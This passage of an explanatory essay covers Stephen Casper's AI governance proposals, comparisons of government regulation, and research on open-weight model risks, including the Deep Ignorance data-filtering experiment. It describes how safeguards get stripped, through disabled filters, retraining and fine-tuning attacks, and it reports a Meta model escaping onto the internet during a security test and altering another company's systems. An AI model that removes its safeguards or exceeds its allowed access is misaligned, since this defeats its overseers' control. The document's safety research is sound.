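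| Purpose | What governments would provide or require |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | An institute that studies risks and tests systems |
| Tell officials which systems exist | Registration of advanced models; basic facts about each model and its intended behaviour; records of computing resources |
| Look for dangers | Risk assessments by the developer; risk assessments by an independent third party |
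| Show how developers handle dangers | Plans to reduce risks to society; a summary of security measures; a record of any shutdown procedures |
| Follow events after release | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Make the records count | Public access to redacted records; comparison of records in court; protection for whistleblowers |

Comparison in court is the most unusual goal, meant to stop the other requirements from becoming empty paperwork. Suppose a model helps someone cause serious harm and the victims sue its developer. The court could compare the developer's risk assessments and safety plans with those of its competitors. If the competitors had all run a test that the defendant skipped, the defendant would look careless. Knowing this, each developer would have a reason to keep up with its most careful rivals.

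At present, companies often have an incentive not to document dangers. Lawyers warn them against it because an engineer's email about a defect can later persuade a jury. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal ruling over a fire in a Ford Pinto, as a case in which internal documents hurt the company. If the law requires every developer to write an assessment, none can protect itself by writing nothing. But a developer can still make its assessment as bland as possible, and the comparison with competitors works only if at least one of them has been careful.

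### Seven governments compared

Casper and his co-authors checked how many of the goals seven governments had met by February 2025. Their ratings add up as follows.

| Government | Met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
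| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom had each met only one goal, which was to have a public AI institute. No government had arranged for courts to compare developers' records. The ratings overstate Brazil's and Canada's progress. The authors treated Brazil's bill as law when only the Senate had approved it, and Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025.

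Several goals that had no American counterpart in early 2025 have since been written into law, but only at state level. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

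Britain has made less progress toward AI legislation. The paper predicted draft legislation within months, but Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that the prime minister wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill.

### What reporting duties cost

Casper and his co-authors answer two complaints about their goals. The first is that they would burden developers. The co-authors reply that paperwork is less of a burden than a ban, and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. This is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, but smaller developers have made fewer promises and have fewer lawyers, so the burden on them depends largely on where the law sets its threshold.

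The other complaint is that reporting duties lead to heavier regulation. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. Hiscott adds that lawmakers would have to pass separate, substantive rules to go further. Both replies depend on lawmakers responding mostly to evidence, but an agency that already collects reports may also attract lobbying from people who want it to do more.

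In a November 2025 post on Bluesky, Casper wrote that he had more or less stopped paying attention to companies' evaluation reports because they were "way too easy to game". But nine of the 15 goals would require companies to document something. Unless outside auditors and courts check those documents, the law could lead companies to write many more reports that are easy to game.

He had already helped show how weak such evidence can be. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024), which Casper co-authored, examined whether AI made biological attacks more likely. The first experiment it reviewed had students use chatbots to plan an attack, but did not compare them with people who had only the internet. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, made that comparison with 45 people, and OpenAI did so with 100. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for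 people who also had a chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from one of its models, but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the result.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. They noted that an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skills and a way to release the agent, and that no study had tested whether information from a chatbot made a whole attack more likely to succeed. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect, and Peppin and colleagues left open the possibility that later models could be dangerous. By the summer of 2025, as Casper noted on Bluesky, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were warning that new models were close to thresholds for helping novices with dangerous tasks. Lawmakers who waited for the 2024 evidence to change would have had little time to prepare.

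In the biology paper, Peppin and colleagues advised governments not to mandate assessments that lacked scientific rigour, whereas in *Pitfalls* Casper and his co-authors wanted compulsory risk assessments immediately. The recommendations seem to conflict, but a law could follow both by setting standards for the assessments and tightening them as methods improve.

### The case for reactive government

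Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more careful case for waiting. He thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. But he told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that democratic government is supposed to be reactive, responding to the public's impulses.

Ball worries mainly about path dependency, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. Lawmakers who do not yet understand the technology may regulate the wrong thing, and the mistake may be hard to undo. For instance, they could concentrate on rogue AI and miss the danger of companies that become too powerful, or they could hinder the open-weight models that might keep those companies in check. Ball also expects interest groups to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs from competition.

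Ball's objection applies to some process rules too. He thinks thresholds based on computing power will become outdated, and he would rather use research spending to decide which companies the rules cover, because companies already track it carefully for tax deductions. He also prefers private inspectors, licensed and audited by the government, to direct supervision by officials. But he makes an exception for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which he thinks would help in almost any future. He opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53. He and Casper largely agree on the rules that Casper most wants passed now.

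Bommasani's group also moved closer to Casper's position. In July 2025, all seventeen members and three others published new proposals and disclosed several authors' industry ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. They now wanted governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harms after release, and to protect independent researchers from legal threats.

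The group still differed from Casper in wanting to encourage testing before release rather than require it, and it was warier of thresholds based on cost or computing power. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Casper suggested on Bluesky that October that this idea was so obvious that people must have some other reason for repeating it. It is still useful in practice, because a chatbot that tells an attacker only what he could have found with a search engine adds little danger.

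### Work for governments and the public

Casper's documented influence on lawmakers is mostly indirect. During his doctorate, which was supported by a Future of Life Institute fellowship, he helped write the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. The report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a review of the evidence by 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for safety research. Such documents can shape what officials believe, but it is hard to trace any particular law to one of their many writers.

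He and his colleagues have also proposed adding characters that would mark text as AI-generated to Unicode, the international standard for text characters. In October 2025 he announced that the Unicode Consortium had registered the proposal. Registration only puts it up for consideration, but adoption would make one of his 15 goals easier to carry out. He also makes his case in public talks, such as *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025).

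On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Casper posted on Bluesky, linking to the governor's website and calling the news a "monumental milestone for AI governance". In November 2025 he criticised a leaked draft of a federal executive order against state AI laws. Opponents of those laws described them as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Casper found this absurd, since big technology companies had fought hard against many of the same bills.

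He also co-wrote *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), which surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025 about 18 proposed AI policies. A majority supported 17 of them, and 75% of all answers were "support" or "strong support". The figure was 80% among liberal-leaning respondents and 67% among conservative-leaning ones. Labeling AI-generated content had the most support, at 91%. Slowing the overall pace of AI development had the least, at 38%, although Casper himself would slow it tenfold if he could.

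Even with a random sample, a survey of 300 people has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, and the results for a single state would be much less certain. People may also support a precaution more readily in a survey than they would after hearing its downsides. But larger polls have had similar results. Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californians that summer and found support for requiring companies to test their most advanced systems and explain how they will prevent harm. Support differed only slightly by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found concern about AI in both parties nationwide.

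### A report written before the disaster

Casper's most direct attempt to prompt action before the evidence is complete came in October 2026. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which he wrote with Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others, uses a planning technique in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask why. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and includes nine predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. According to the Belfer Center, the paper draws on safety research and on three years of criminal misuse of advanced AI.

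Casper told Pazzanese that he hoped the report would help prevent an attack or, failing that, help people respond sensibly enough to prevent a second or third. He and his co-authors based their definition of a major event partly on existing AI laws, so that a real attack could be compared with the dangers lawmakers had in mind. They expect such an event to involve biological, chemical or cyber harm, which companies and government institutes already test for. They argue that the outcome depends largely on choices companies and governments are making now, above all how well they safeguard models.

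Published predictions will make it harder for a company to say after an attack that nobody could have foreseen it. But they concern how a first attack would happen, not how likely one is, so they give little reason to act to someone who considers an attack unlikely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a more gradual danger, with terrorists using ordinary commercial and open-source tools as they become available. Similarly, Juelich (2026), one of Casper's co-authors, reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations.

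Dramatic warnings can also do harm. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that predictions of technological catastrophe helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. *Pitfalls* lacks this sort of precedent, which matters because attention given to one danger is unavailable for another.

Estimates of the likely losses would help lawmakers compare the dangers. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but both sides would have to state how likely they think a disaster is and how much it would cost.

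## How does he think the risks of open-weight models should be managed?

Most of the rules Casper wants depend on a developer being able to change its model after release, and a company that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's computers.

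In a November 2025 talk to AI safety researchers, Casper said it was hard to overstate the good that open-weight models do by spreading power and letting outsiders study advanced AI. He does not argue for banning them, and he expects developers to keep releasing them, which follows from his view that powerful AI will spread. But anyone can modify an open-weight model, nobody can reliably monitor its use, and a user can switch off any filter that comes with it. He mentioned some 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, that people had retrained specifically to have no safeguards. That number reflects demand for such models but doesn't measure harm, since many users may only want a chatbot that refuses less often.

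He and Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote about managing these risks for a wider scientific audience in an October 2025 comment in *Nature*. In the 2026 paper, Casper and his co-authors favour a balance of open and closed models. They acknowledge that some models might be too dangerous to release openly even with safeguards, that others might concentrate too much power if kept closed, and that some might be dangerous either way.

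### Two image generators

Casper's main historical case is from 2022, when two companies released similar technology four months apart (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*).

In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes realistic images from written descriptions. It kept the model on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data and hired outside testers. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of real people on a large scale.

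Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights that August. The company had trained it on loosely filtered internet images, which included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. It came with a licence and a content filter, but the company couldn't enforce the licence and users could turn off the filter. Within weeks, new software let people adapt the model to depict a particular person using a few photographs. Versions of Stable Diffusion became leading tools for making sexual images of people, mostly women and girls, without their consent.

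OpenAI's precautions could not help someone whose photographs a stranger had put into Stable Diffusion. Casper concludes that making individual products safe is not enough to make the ecosystem safe. An abuser needs only one capable model without working safeguards, so the best-protected model is a poor guide to how much abuse will occur.

The comparison does not show that open weights alone caused the harm, because Stable Diffusion also had worse training data. A closed model can cause the same kind of harm if its owner allows it. Kamachee and colleagues note that Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour at the peak of its misuse around the turn of 2026.

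### What the deepfake evidence shows about cause

Stability AI's next model helps separate the effects of openness from those of training data. The company released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, again with open weights, but filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained that the new model was bad at generating sexual content. The company appears to have stopped filtering for its next major version, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image and video models.

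| Model | Sexual images filtered from training data? | Modified versions tagged as sexual | Number for every 100 non-sexual versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of sexual versions fell about 200-fold from the first model to the second, but the ratios imply that non-sexual versions also fell about 80-fold, from roughly 76,000 to 930. Most of the drop therefore happened because people abandoned the model for all purposes. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions fell by a factor of about 2.5. Filtering may still have caused much of the overall drop, since some users said they had left because of it, but users also complained that the model was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues call the result a strong association and acknowledge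 that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

Their study of video generators is weaker evidence about cause. In October 2025 they counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in searches on Reddit and Civitai. Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of the results in sexual Reddit forums and 16% in ordinary ones. On Civitai, it was used to make 94% of the sexual videos they counted, but also 91% of the other videos, so the 94% figure mostly reflects its popularity. The researchers counted sexual content in general as a stand-in for content made without consent.

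Wan also casts doubt on whether filtering is enough. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence, that it had filtered sexual material from the training data, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the ability back in. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. Without better disclosure, they could show which models people misused but could not directly test which precautions would have prevented the misuse.

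### *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering much more directly, through a controlled experiment on language models trained from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology. Casper and Kyle O'Brien were equal lead authors, and Casper led the attacks on the finished models.

The team's full filter had two stages. A language model first drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then decided which of the rest to remove. It used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. This was simpler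 but also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers tested them with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing would score 25%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a format that gave the model no list of answers to compare. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

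The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. Each step of fine-tuning slightly adjusts a model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the alternative safeguards that the researchers had added after the main training.

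In his talk, Casper said that safeguards added after the main training resist tampering for a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best. He credited filtering, which happens earlier, with roughly a tenfold improvement over those methods. The 2026 paper puts the best post-training methods at several hundred steps, still far below 10,000.

The figures also come from different kinds of test. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of post-training safeguards often report resistance to thousands of examples, but that outside testers then defeat them within several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result came from the team that built the filter. They tried hard to defeat it and released the models publicly, but acknowledged that a different attack might work better.

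O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need dangerous information instead. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle obtaining that material would be.

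Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, helped with this problem and worked well with filtering. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant documents. This weakness matters more if an attacker needs help understanding the documents than if they could have read them without the model.

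Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Results are mixed even for knowledge, since another team found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small and weak for their time, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a leading model, which might infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

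### Sixteen open problems

The 2026 paper, which has 22 authors, lists 16 problems in five areas that researchers would need to solve to make such safeguards reliable. The table gives one problem from each area.

| Area | Purpose | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep a model from learning dangerous things | Can a model acquire a dangerous ability from data that all looks harmless? |
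| Tamper-resistant training | Make safeguards survive later modification | How can a model resist using harmful information that it looks up? |
| Tampering evaluations | Find out what a model could do after someone modifies it | How can testers check thousands of modified models at reasonable cost? |
| Staged deployment | Widen access gradually and watch for trouble before full release | If a developer releases part of a model and keeps the rest on its servers, can users reconstruct the hidden part? |
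| Tracing models | Work out where a model came from and who changed it | How can an identifying mark in the weights survive ordinary modification? |

The first three areas concern what malicious users can do with a model, and the last two mainly provide information. Staged deployment gives a developer time to reconsider before publishing the weights. The company can first offer the model through its own service for some months, see how people misuse it, and add safeguards.

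The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* covers a wider range of measures, including some that need no new science. A company can check who its customers are, stop offering downloads of a model that proves dangerous, or decide not to publish the weights at all. The institute's technical staff rated training-data filtering and audits with full access to the model among the most important measures, but called their ratings best guesses. Casper had worked at the institute, which was also a partner in *Deep Ignorance*, so these ratings aren't an independent endorsement of his research.

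Developers report little of this work. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the gpt-oss report described tests in which the developer deliberately retrained the model to be harmful. The researchers note that companies may have done more than they reported.

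In a later review of more models, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez, Casper and colleagues found much the same. They argue that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which miss the distinct risks of open release. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning evaluation suited to those risks. Of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none.

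### The argument for openness

Much of the AI industry wants policymakers to avoid restricting open models too soon. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other organisations, argues that open weights let more people find and fix flaws. It adds that relying on a few closed models leaves society exposed if one fails, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it gains if thousands of organisations run their own models. Thinking Machines, which builds open models, makes a similar case in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, warning that expertise could otherwise become concentrated in a few laboratories.

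Casper accepts most of this, and both companies acknowledge that open models carry risks. EleutherAI, a research group that signed Nvidia's letter, was also a partner in *Deep Ignorance*, so a group can support open release and also work on safeguards for it. The dispute is over when safeguards should be required. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but Casper thinks lawmakers who wait for demonstrated harm will often act too late.

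Many defenders of openness also want to judge a release by its marginal risk. OpenAI applied this standard to gpt-oss and concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model performed nearly as well.

Casper has dismissed marginal risk as too obvious to need repeating, but his papers discuss it more fully. Kamachee and colleagues respond to the claim that safeguards on a new model are pointless once an unsafe one is available, arguing that inconvenience deters many people. A large share of people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, often with little technical skill, who will tend to use whatever is easiest. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%.

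This answer works well for deepfakes, where each teenager who is discouraged from making them reduces the harm. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a determined group needs only one capable model and will put up with inconvenience to get it. With such weapons, the first dangerous release matters far more than the tenth, so the marginal-risk standard is persuasive once such a model is public.

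But the standard also has a flaw when developers compare each model with the best open model already available. If every new release gives an attacker 10% more help than the last, no single release adds much, but eight of them more than double the help. A fixed limit avoids this problem. OpenAI used one as well when it retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it, and found that the retrained model did not reach the level of biological or cyber ability that the company calls "High".

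Casper and his co-authors admit that nobody yet knows how much risk open models add beyond that from closed ones. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Their 2026 paper put open models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that the average lag has been four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an example of what defenders now face, reporting that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for around $1,000 each.

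### Current policy

Some laws already address the misuse of image generators. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets the sharing of intimate images without consent. In April 2025, Arkansas went further by allowing its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. This is close to what Casper's research supports, though a court would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a model that anyone can modify.

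The federal government's voluntary safety review of new AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from review. One of his examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, which would apparently exempt it from the review.

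The exemption is hard to defend on Casper's reasoning, because developers can't repair an open model after release as they can a closed one, so it has to be safe enough beforehand. Users can remove the safeguards that reviewers tested, which is a common objection to review but also a good reason to test what a model can do after someone has modified it. Few developers report doing such tests.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail review, and to enforce the ban through the websites that distribute them and the cloud companies that run them. Civitai's experience suggests that such a ban might work only partly. In May 2025 the site banned models designed to imitate real people, a move the news site 404 Media called a major blow to the makers of sexual deepfakes. But users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and moved them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for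 nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A national ban could cover both sites but not foreign ones, so MacCarthy wants cooperation with China, and thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model, open or closed, had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market.
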